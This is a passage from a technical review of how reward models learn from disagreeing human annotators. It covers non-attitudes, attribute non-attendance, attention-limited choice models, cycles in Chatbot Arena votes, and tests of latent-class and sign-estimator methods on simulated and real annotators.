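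Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response solve this problem: whether it passes a low bar and whether it passes a high bar. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low bar and 50% put it above the high bar, the standard deviation equals the distance between the bars. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the standard deviation is about twice that distance. They report better results than earlier methods on four datasets, but their labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, and may not reflect how much people disagree.

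### Disputed by whom, and over which attribute

Even a perfectly estimated range shows only that a response's score is disputed, not whether subgroups of annotators want different things. Suppose half of one company's annotators always judge helpfulness and the other half always judge harm, while at a second company every annotator judges helpfulness in the morning and harm in the afternoon. Only the first company has subgroups that want different things, but the pooled comparisons would look the same, so distributional preference learning would predict the same ranges for both.

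The range also doesn't show which attribute is in dispute. A well-formatted answer with a factual error may have a wide range because some annotators ignored accuracy, or because they all noticed the error and some dislike the formatting. Some of the disagreement may not reflect lasting differences between annotators. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether split votes come from such differences or from people who had no real preference but had to choose.

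Later methods try to model the people who disagree. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats different groups' conflicting preferences as separate objectives. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and scores responses accordingly. Such a model could distinguish the two companies if the data recorded which comparisons came from the same annotator.

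## Chatbot votes by crowdworkers, experts and the public

Anthropic told its annotators whether to judge helpfulness or harm, so researchers knew the criterion behind each choice. Many developers ask only which answer is better and let annotators decide what matters. Several recent studies measure how much such annotators disagree, and a few estimate how strongly individuals respond to named attributes. There is much less evidence on whether anyone ignores an attribute completely.

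### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged every comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group do not vary.

With only two people per group, half the comparisons have no expert majority. Depending on how the analyst breaks ties, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels in 23.6% of these (one group might call a tie, for example) and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the dataset's creators and the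 experts they recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 such comparisons.

These figures do not show that experts and crowdworkers use different attributes. Suppose everyone in both groups picks the better answer 82% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Both groups would then be unanimous in about half of all comparisons, and would choose opposite winners in about 9% of those by chance. The calculation is rough because annotators could also declare a tie. A proper test would compare one pair of experts with another pair, which requires four experts per comparison.

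Jha's experiment with AI judges is better evidence that the groups differ. Three open language models judged a sample of the same comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The cause of this gap is still unknown. Jha first attributed it to noisy labels, but noise would produce a larger gap for more consistent judges, and their gap was smaller.

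Despite this disagreement, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models identically. A model's win rate averages over thousands of comparisons, so most disagreements cancel. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, and all but one pair of models next to each other in the ranking were at least 2.5 points apart. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples.

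MultiPref has only six models, so Jha calculated how likely the order would be to change in a longer ranking. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, there is an 86% chance that at least one changes place, and with twenty it is almost certain. The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a normal curve, which is hard to check with only six models.

Jha expects disagreement to affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels, but did not train one to test this. The effect depends largely on the kind of disagreement. Randomly reversed labels mainly shrink the fitted score differences, whereas a consistent difference in what the groups value changes the ratios between weights.

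### Answers that may express no preference

Some annotators may disagree because they have no view on which answer is better. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

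Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, whose users score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100, and found 44 cases in which a user's scores for an identical answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One user typed "Hello" three times, received the same friendly greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They called another 14 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For example, one user gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. In a choice model, a non-attitude means zero weight on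 every attribute, and a constructed preference means weights that change between occasions.

The 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for inconsistency. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content could support a preference. PRISM users rated answers from several models together, so the same greeting may have scored 100 beside poor replies and 10 beside good ones.

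Ghafouri and colleagues then studied PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of the same request. When two prompts meant the same thing, an annotator's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings that were 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

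That is a large effect on safety labels, but it does not show that the remaining labels are better. An annotator who rates nearly everything 100 cannot be inconsistent, so the filter may favour severe raters over people with firm opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. They report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict it.

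Consistency checks also do not detect stable non-attendance, because an annotator who ignores accuracy every time still passes them easily. So does an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer meant informative.

Annotators may also not be strongly committed to their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain each choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised the rejected answer. But the explanation page did not show the two answers side by side, so participants may have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten the text. Missing the swap is therefore weak evidence that they had no preference.

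In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after reversing some labels at random. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. Accuracy on test comparisons fell much less. It dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, so a developer who monitors accuracy alone could easily overlook many labels that express no preference.

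### Weights on named attributes

To estimate what annotators care about, researchers first need a list of attributes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) generated one automatically. The study converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and named the feature, for example "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimated each feature's effect on the votes, holding length constant.

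The researchers applied this method to seven datasets, and the results often conflicted. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in Anthropic's data. A developer who mixes such datasets is therefore combining votes from people with opposing preferences.

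One dataset, Community Alignment, records who cast each vote. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for every annotator on each attribute, then fitted a normal curve to each attribute's weights. The table shows the five attributes on which annotators differed most and the one on which they differed least. Each weight corresponds to a difference of one standard deviation in the attribute. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves.

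| Attribute of the answer | Mean weight | Spread (standard deviation) | Annotators with the opposite sign | Annotators between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% | 13% |
| Drafted text without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% | 19% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% | 8% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% | 16% |
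| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% | 18% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% | 83% |

Most annotators prefer lists, but 18% prefer prose. Adjusting only the weight on lists for each annotator slightly improved predictions of their other votes, raising the AUROC by about 1% with 16 conversations per annotator.

A weight of 0.1 changes the odds of a vote by only about a tenth, so between 8% and 19% of annotators hardly respond to each of the first five attributes. The study cannot show whether these people ignore the attribute or care about it a little, because a normal curve puts nobody at exactly zero. Some may also be careless annotators, whose weights are small on every attribute.

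Each attribute's effect was estimated separately, so the estimate can include the effects of other attributes that accompany it. The negative weight on sustainability is probably an example. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left, and Movva and colleagues conclude from reading the answers that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts.

Accuracy is missing from the list. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their results therefore cannot show how many annotators ignore accuracy.

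Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, come closer to measuring which attributes each annotator ignores. They fit a separate model to each annotator's safety labels to predict whether that annotator will call a text unsafe, based on which named concepts, such as weapons, the text contains. A concept that the model does not use has in effect a weight of zero.

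To check the method, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to label texts twice, first treating weapons as safe and then treating drugs as safe. The model fitted to the first set of labels did not rely on weapon concepts, and the model fitted to the second did not rely on drug concepts. The method can therefore recover a planted blind spot, at least in an AI annotator that follows its instructions consistently.

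Oesterling and colleagues then applied it to 123 people who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some had called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot's reply was harmless and the instructions were to rate only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. People did use different attributes, but the paper does not count how many ignored each concept. A concept's absence from a person's model is also weak evidence that the person ignored it, since the method may drop a concept that has a small weight or that nearly always occurs with another one.

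None of these studies directly measures attribute non-attendance among the people whose choices train AI systems. Survey economists routinely estimate what share of respondents ignore price, but these studies contain no comparable estimate for accuracy. The figure of 70% ignoring accuracy in the worked example was made up.

### When attention changes between comparisons

So far, each annotator's weights have stayed the same from one comparison to the next. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, also give each chatbot user a fixed level of attentiveness, $\eta$, between 0 and 1. They propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a given user chooses it with probability

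$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(\mu-\tfrac12).$$

A user with $\eta=0$ chooses at random. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness $\eta$ and discards the votes of inattentive users. Votes alone do not identify both $\eta$ and $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may have $\eta=1$ and $\mu=0.6$, or $\eta=0.2$ and $\mu=1$. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen expert labels. Even then, a user who ignores accuracy and consistently prefers the weaker model's formatting would seem inattentive, and the developer would discard votes that reflect a real preference.

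Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, instead lets attention vary from comparison to comparison. For answers $i$ and $j$, the log-odds of choosing $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij}=d_{ij}+a_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

Here $R_i$ is the score that answer $i$ would receive after careful thought about everything relevant. The attention multiplier $a_{ij}$, which is zero or positive, measures how much of the true difference affects the choice. The default $d_{ij}$ covers influences unrelated to the true difference, such as the order of the answers or an eye-catching format. Xing takes the form of the equation from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of acquiring it.

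According to this model, votes can split evenly either because the answers are equally good or because one is much better in a way that few annotators notice. For example, the other may be a fluent legal summary with a subtle error. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

More votes help only if annotators give some attention. Suppose there is no default and the analyst wants to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. If attention times the true difference equals 1, Xing's lower bound is 4 votes. If attention falls to a tenth of that level, the bound rises to 325.

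### Whether any single score fits

A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, so its log-odds must add up. If A is ahead of B by 0.4 and B is ahead of C by 2.0, then A must be ahead of C by 2.4. Equivalently, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A must sum to zero:

$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=0.$$

Xing proves that scores which reproduce all the log-odds exist if and only if this sum is zero for every loop of compared answers. Every sum is zero if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, because the fitted scores are then the true scores times a constant. If attention differs between pairs, at least one loop generally has a nonzero sum.

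Xing gives an example in which a fitted model gets the ranking wrong although the majority is right about every pair. To make it concrete, suppose that A is a long and thorough answer, B is a short correct one, and C is the same as B except for a mistake in one sentence. Their true scores are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily spot the mistake when they see B and C together, but comparing either of them with A takes more effort. With Xing's numbers at a moderate scale, and equally many votes on each pair, the results are:

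| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The sum around the loop is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no single set of scores fits. The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B ahead of A, as in the Borda order from the previous section. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, or 64% on average. B comes first because annotators easily see what is wrong with C when they compare it with B.

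Annotators can pass the test even when the scores are wrong. If they consistently prefer short answers but would give up that preference on reflection, the log-odds can still add up perfectly, and the fitted reward will include the preference. Someone who always ignores accuracy also passes, because their choices follow a single score that gives accuracy no weight.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

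Xing applied the test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as one item. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The best single set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. To estimate how much of that 4.2% could come from sampling error, he simulated votes from a population that followed a single set of scores exactly. The simulations left 2.5% unexplained on average, and only 0.8% of them left at least as much unexplained as the real votes did.

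This is decent evidence that no single score generated the votes, but the misfit is small, at roughly 0.0013 bits per vote after a correction for noise. For comparison, the outcome of a fair coin flip is one bit. The result also depends on how Xing handled ties, which made up 31% of the votes. When he counted each tie as half a win for each model, the misfit was no longer significant at the 5% level.

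People whose attention never changes can also produce this misfit, so it does not show that attention varied. Suppose the population of the worked example, where nobody's weights change, compares three answers with equal formatting and accuracy levels of 0, 1 and 2. Each one-unit improvement wins about 64% of votes, a log-odds of 0.56. If a single score fitted the votes, the two-unit improvement would have a log-odds of 1.11, but it actually has a log-odds of 0.62, or 65% of votes.

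Stable tastes can even produce the same votes as Xing's three-answer example. Suppose 60% of people like thorough answers and always rank A first, while 40% want short ones and always rank A last. If everyone in the second group and four fifths of the first prefer B to C, A again wins 60% of votes against each of the others and B wins 88% against C. No one in this population overlooks anything, and there is no hidden true ranking for the model to get wrong. A developer would have to decide how to combine the two groups' tastes. In Xing's version, the remedy is instead to help annotators compare A with the other answers more carefully.

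Chatbot Arena's votes come from many people and many prompts, and the prompts are another source of cycles. One model may be better at code and another at conversation, and different pairs of models may have received different mixes of requests. Xing acknowledges that pooling people and prompts could explain the result. Testing whether the log-odds add up for one person would require that person to judge the same pairs repeatedly, which a later section discusses.

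### Response times and gaze

Xing also looked for evidence of attention beyond the choices themselves, in an older perception experiment. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. They also recorded how long each choice took and where the participant looked.

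Each one-step increase in the true difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. Xing treats this sixfold range as a direct measurement of differences in the attention multiplier, which reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention. But the multiplier was compared between people, like the scale in earlier sections, so the range isn't evidence that one person's attention changes from choice to choice.

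Response times gave more information than choices about how much closer one bar was to the target. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is little for one trial but can add up over many.

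Participants were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. For the same true difference, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step in the true difference. Looking longer may have influenced the choice, or participants may have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose.

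Chatbot answers are harder to study through response times. A vote may be slow because the answers are close in quality, because they are long, or because the annotator stopped to check a fact. A quick vote may come from someone who saw an obvious error or looked only at the formatting. As in the eye-tracking surveys of shoppers, time spent on an answer does not show which of its attributes affected the choice.

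## Latent-class reward models tested on 200 simulated people

A latent-class model of chatbot feedback needs a separate reward model for each class. Several research teams have fitted such models with an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM). Their tests show that EM can find sharply opposed groups of simulated annotators, but provide much weaker evidence that it finds groups of real annotators.

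### Assigning annotators and refitting

A developer who knew each annotator's class could fit a reward model to each class, and one who had the reward models could work out the classes. EM starts from a guess and alternates between these two tasks. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a simple version. The first step puts annotator $n$ in the class whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable:

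$$q_n=\arg\max_q\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}\sigma\big(r_q(y^w_{nt})-r_q(y^l_{nt})\big).$$

Here $r_q$ is the reward model of class $q$, and $y^w_{nt}$ and $y^l_{nt}$ are the answers that annotator $n$ preferred and rejected in comparison $t$. The second step fits a Bradley–Terry model to the choices of the annotators in each class. The algorithm repeats both steps until no annotator changes class.

Anna and Ben are two invented annotators. Each judges four pairs of answers that differ only by one unit of accuracy and four that differ only by one unit of formatting. The starting guess gives class 1 a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on formatting, and class 2 a weight of 0 on accuracy and 1 on formatting.

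| | Chose the accurate answer | Chose the tidy answer | Probability of these choices, class 1 | Probability of these choices, class 2 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.0096 | 0.0066 | Class 1 |
| Ben | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.0035 | 0.0066 | Class 2 |

In the second step, each weight is the logarithm of the odds in the choices, because each pair differs in only one attribute. Anna chose the accurate answer three times out of four, which gives class 1 a weight of log 3, or about 1.10, on accuracy. Ben chose it half the time, so class 2 gets a weight of 0. Both classes get 1.10 on formatting. With these weights Anna still fits class 1 better and Ben class 2, so the algorithm stops with one class for annotators who check accuracy and another for those who ignore it.

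That conclusion rests on a single choice. A softer version of EM, like the one Vij and Krueger used on travel diaries, calculates a 59% probability that Anna belongs to class 1 and a 65% probability that Ben belongs to class 2, rather than assigning each of them to one class. Each person's choices then count towards both classes in those proportions. After one round the accuracy weights are 0.65 and 0.39, and with further rounds the two classes merge at 0.51, the weight a pooled model would give. Hard assignment can therefore turn chance differences into classes when each annotator makes few choices.

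### Sixty annotators played by GPT-4

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their version on annotators simulated by the language model GPT-4 from written descriptions of each group's preferences. They mixed 60 annotators, 30 from each of two groups, and fitted two reward models. In all three pairs of groups they tried, the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after the fourth round.

Without classes, a reward model pooled across the same simulated annotators predicted about 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

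In a smaller experiment with film reviews, the majority group, 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews and ignored length, while the other 20% preferred short reviews and ignored tone. A language model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues propose training for the worst-off group, an objective discussed in a later section.

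Sorting 60 annotators correctly is a success, but GPT-4 follows its instructions much more consistently than people follow their tastes. Two groups with opposed instructions are also easier to separate than people whose weights differ by degree.

### Two hundred people built from interviews

Aouad and colleagues made their simulated population more varied by drawing on about 2,500 "digital twins", each based on one American's answers to roughly 500 questions about demographics, personality, values and reasoning. They picked 200 twins, half to cover the range of answers and half at random. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a summary of each person's answers and asked it to choose between two chatbot responses as that person would. They recorded the probability it gave to each response for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

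They used these probabilities to estimate a weight vector for each simulated person, with 2,880 unlabelled features of the answers as attributes. They treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the true population average, then generated new choices from the fitted weights. The paper describes a dataset of 4,000 users, drawn with replacement from the 200, who make five comparisons each. That gives 20,000 comparisons, but the paper's main results use 200,000.

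Each method received two scores. The angular error is the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights, where 0° means the ratios between weights are all correct and 90° means the two vectors are unrelated. The disagreement rate is the share of the 43,834 pairs that the estimated weights and the true average weights rank differently.

### The sign estimator

The method that Aouad and colleagues propose doesn't look for classes at all. It uses the same pooled comparisons as a standard reward model but a different measure of fit. The Bradley–Terry likelihood rewards a model for matching the share of people who choose each answer. The sign estimator only counts how often the higher-scoring answer is the one that the annotator chose. It picks the reward $r$ that maximises

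$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y^w_i)-r(y^l_i)\big),$$

where the sign is 1 if the preferred answer scores higher and −1 if it scores lower.

This recovers the average if people's weights are symmetric around it, meaning that any deviation from the average is as common as the opposite deviation. If two answers have the same average utility, then for everyone who leans towards the first, someone else leans equally far towards the second. The logit curve is symmetric too, so the votes split evenly. If the first answer's average utility rises, its share of votes rises above half. The majority therefore always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. A reward that ranks answers by average utility predicts the majority's choice on every pair, and no other reward can make fewer errors.

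The assumption is weaker than the condition under which the pooled model works. For example, a mixed logit with normally distributed weights satisfies the assumption even if the weights are correlated. The sign estimator would also be right in the earlier counterexample, where half of people have weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), because the two groups deviate from the average by equal and opposite amounts.

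The estimator also has drawbacks. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. Their proof guarantees only that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error bound takes eight times as many. The estimator recovers only the direction of the average weights, not their size.

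### How close each method came

Aouad and colleagues also increased the differences between the simulated people, by multiplying the variance of their weights by up to 12.

| Variance of the weights | Angle, pooled model | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, pooled model | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| × 4 | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
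| × 8 | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| × 12 | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

On the original population, the sign estimator cut the angle by about a third and disagreement by 29%. The paper's text says disagreement fell from roughly 13% to under 8%, a cut of 40%, but the more precise figures support 29%. The simulated people were not chosen to satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method apparently tolerates some asymmetry.

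An angle of 63° matters less than it seems. If answers differed equally in all 2,880 directions, an error of that size would reverse the ranking of 35% of pairs. It reversed about 12%, so much of the error must lie in directions in which real answers rarely differ. The disagreement rate is a better guide than the angle to what a chatbot trained on these rewards would do, at least while its answers resemble the ones in the data.

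Differences between people also probably don't cause most of the pooled model's error. If they did, quadrupling the variance should have increased the angle a lot, but it added less than three degrees. Much of the 63° angle probably comes from estimating 2,880 weights from noisy choices, which is hard even when everyone agrees. Some of the sign estimator's advantage may therefore come from how it handles noise, or from its training settings, which the researchers tuned separately.

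### Why more classes did worse

Aouad and colleagues ran Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm on the same data with two, three and five classes, and averaged the weights of the classes to estimate the population average. With two classes, the estimate was closer to that average than the pooled model's. Three and five classes did worse than two. The sign estimator was more accurate than all of these, although it doesn't use which choices came from the same person.

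They suggest two reasons for the decline: more classes leave fewer people in each, which makes the weights noisier, and the algorithm may stop at a poor solution. Errors in assigning people to classes are another likely cause. On average, two of the simulated people differed by about ten percentage points in their probability of choosing the first answer in a random pair. Suppose there are two classes, and on each comparison members of one choose a certain answer 55% of the time and members of the other 45%. Even a developer who knew both reward models perfectly would put only 59% of people in the right class after five comparisons per person. Most classes found this way would be mixtures, as with Anna and Ben.

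The averaging may also have hurt the results. The paper's text weights each class by its number of members, but the pseudocode weights all classes equally. In the worked example, where 70% of annotators ignore accuracy, equal weighting would raise the average ratio of accuracy to formatting from 0.9 to 1.5, even if the algorithm recovered both classes perfectly.

This comparison fairly tests methods for finding the average, but it does not show whether the classes matched real subgroups. Errors from assigning people to the wrong class can cancel out in an average, so a model could score well even if its classes described no one. A model that found the subgroups but estimated their weights noisily could score badly. The 200 simulated people had no known subgroups to check the classes against.

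The people are also simulated. Language models have predicted the interviewees' answers to held-out survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but this does not show that GPT-4o-mini can predict which chatbot answers they would like. Using a single model to simulate 200 people may well make them too similar. According to a later summary of the work, Aouad and colleagues have since found that the sign estimator also predicts preferences better on real human feedback. But no one knows the true average utility of real annotators, so such a test can only measure how well the estimator predicts their choices.

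### When most people ignore an attribute

Attribute non-attendance is a common way for the symmetry assumption to fail. In the worked example, the average weight on accuracy is 0.9, and the 70% of annotators who ignore accuracy are 0.9 below that average. Symmetry would require 70% of annotators to have a weight of 1.8, which is 0.9 above the average, but none do. If everyone who attends to an attribute has the same weight, symmetry holds only when exactly half of people ignore it.

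With the 70% split, the majority can prefer the answer with the lower average utility, as it did when the tidy, wrong answer Q narrowly beat the correct but unformatted answer P. A method trained to predict the winner of each pair will tend to favour Q.

The worked example is simple enough to calculate what the sign estimator would recover from unlimited data:

| | Ratio of accuracy to formatting | Random pairs ranked differently from the average |
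|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0.90 | 0% |
| Sign estimator | 0.66 | 4.8% |
| Pooled model | 0.56 | 7.1% |

The sign estimator removes less than a third of the pooled model's error in the ratio, and it still ranks Q above P. So a developer who suspects that most annotators ignore accuracy can't rely on it to recover the average.

A latent-class model doesn't need symmetry. With enough choices per person, two classes would fit this population exactly, and weighting them by size would give the right ratio. Checking whether the model finds the right classes requires data with known groups.

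### Countries and personalities

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ran two such tests in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Their method combines the soft version of EM with direct preference optimization, so it trains a separate language model for each class.

The first test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The researchers simulated 1,500 users from these countries, who each answered 32 poll questions with the probabilities found in their country's poll. They paired each answer with a randomly chosen rejected one, and did not give the algorithm anyone's country. For each country, they took the resulting model that suited it best and measured how often that model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. Accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single pooled model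 and 74.0% for models trained separately on each country's data. Even perfect knowledge of the groups added only one percentage point, so this test could hardly have shown whether the algorithm found them.

Chidambaram and colleagues emphasize the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers more. This gap was larger with EM than with the pooled model in every country. It was also larger with EM than with the known groups, which they take as a sign that the algorithm found further structure within countries. A simpler explanation is that EM produced scores on a larger scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1.3 widens every gap by 30% without changing which answer scores higher.

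The second test is more informative, and it happens to include non-attendance. The researchers invented three personalities, which choose the phrase that suits them best according to five personality traits:

| Trait | Personality 1 (30%) | Personality 2 (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Conscientiousness | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Extraversion | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 0 | 0 | 2 |
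| Neuroticism | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each simulated user made one choice, either between two phrases or among three. The table shows how often the best model for each personality favoured the preferred phrase.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
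| Personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Personalities 1 and 2 have exactly opposite preferences, which cancel in the pooled model, so it predicts their choices barely better than chance. EM with two phrases is no better overall. With three, it closes about a sixth of the average gap between the pooled model and one with known personalities. EM therefore only weakly recovered the three groups, even though they are very different, but having one choice per person makes this a very hard test. A later section explains why a third option helps.

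Both tests also give EM a slight advantage over the pooled model, because the researchers used the evaluation data to pick the best of several models for each group. Neither score measures how many users ended up in the right class. Shirali and colleagues object that EM lacks guarantees here. Chidambaram and colleagues agree that the result depends on the starting guess, which they generate with a simpler clustering method.

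### Fourteen known attributes

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, tested whether classes match known attributes instead of known people. They used two datasets that rate answers separately on 14 attributes in total, such as factual accuracy, humour and verbosity. For each attribute, they turned the ratings into comparisons in which the higher-rated answer won, then mixed all the comparisons and removed the attribute labels. Each comparison thus simulated the choice of a judge who ignored every attribute but one.

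The latent-class model contains several reward models that share the internal representation of an existing reward model. A small network predicts from the prompt how much each should count. The latent-class model does not use annotators' identities, so its classes describe comparisons rather than people. After training, the researchers checked how well the best reward model for each attribute predicted the comparisons on that attribute.

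On the dataset with nine attributes, the best reward models averaged 92%, against 66% for a single pooled model. On the other dataset, they averaged 81%, against about 76%. Little of this improvement came from letting the class probabilities depend on the prompt, since the same mixture with fixed probabilities reached about 87% and 80%.

The pooled model did much worse on some attributes than it did on average. It agreed with 88% of judgments of humour, but only 42% of judgments of factual accuracy and 33% of judgments of scientific rigour. So in this mixture, accurate answers tended to lose to answers with other strengths, and the pooled model learned to score them lower.

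These are the best results of any test here, and they show that a mixture can separate conflicting criteria without labels, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the conflicts more visible by removing training pairs on which all attributes agreed, and they again used the test data to pick the best reward model for each attribute. Sometimes one reward model was best for several attributes. A developer with unlabelled comparisons would not know which reward model had learned accuracy. Shen and colleagues address this with a second stage that uses 50 labelled examples per attribute to match reward models to stated criteria.

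### Twenty-one real annotators

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested classes on real people, using data from 21 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a short list of numbers for each worker from that worker's choices, used these lists to split the workers into two classes, and trained a reward model for each class.

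The pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of choices, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are so close to chance (50%) that the differences between them are almost no evidence about subgroups. The pooled model's weak result suggests a problem with the training as well as with pooling. The similarities between workers were also unstable. The paper lists the most similar pairs of workers for two versions of the model, one with twice as many numbers per worker as the other, and no pair appears in both lists. Shashidhar and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they had no known groups to compare with theirs.

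### Setting some weights to zero

The latent-class models in this section do not fix any weight at zero the way survey researchers do, so each class can have any weights. If 30% of annotators ended up in a class with a small weight on accuracy, a developer could not tell whether they all ignored accuracy, all cared about it a little, or were a mix of people who ignored it and people who checked it.

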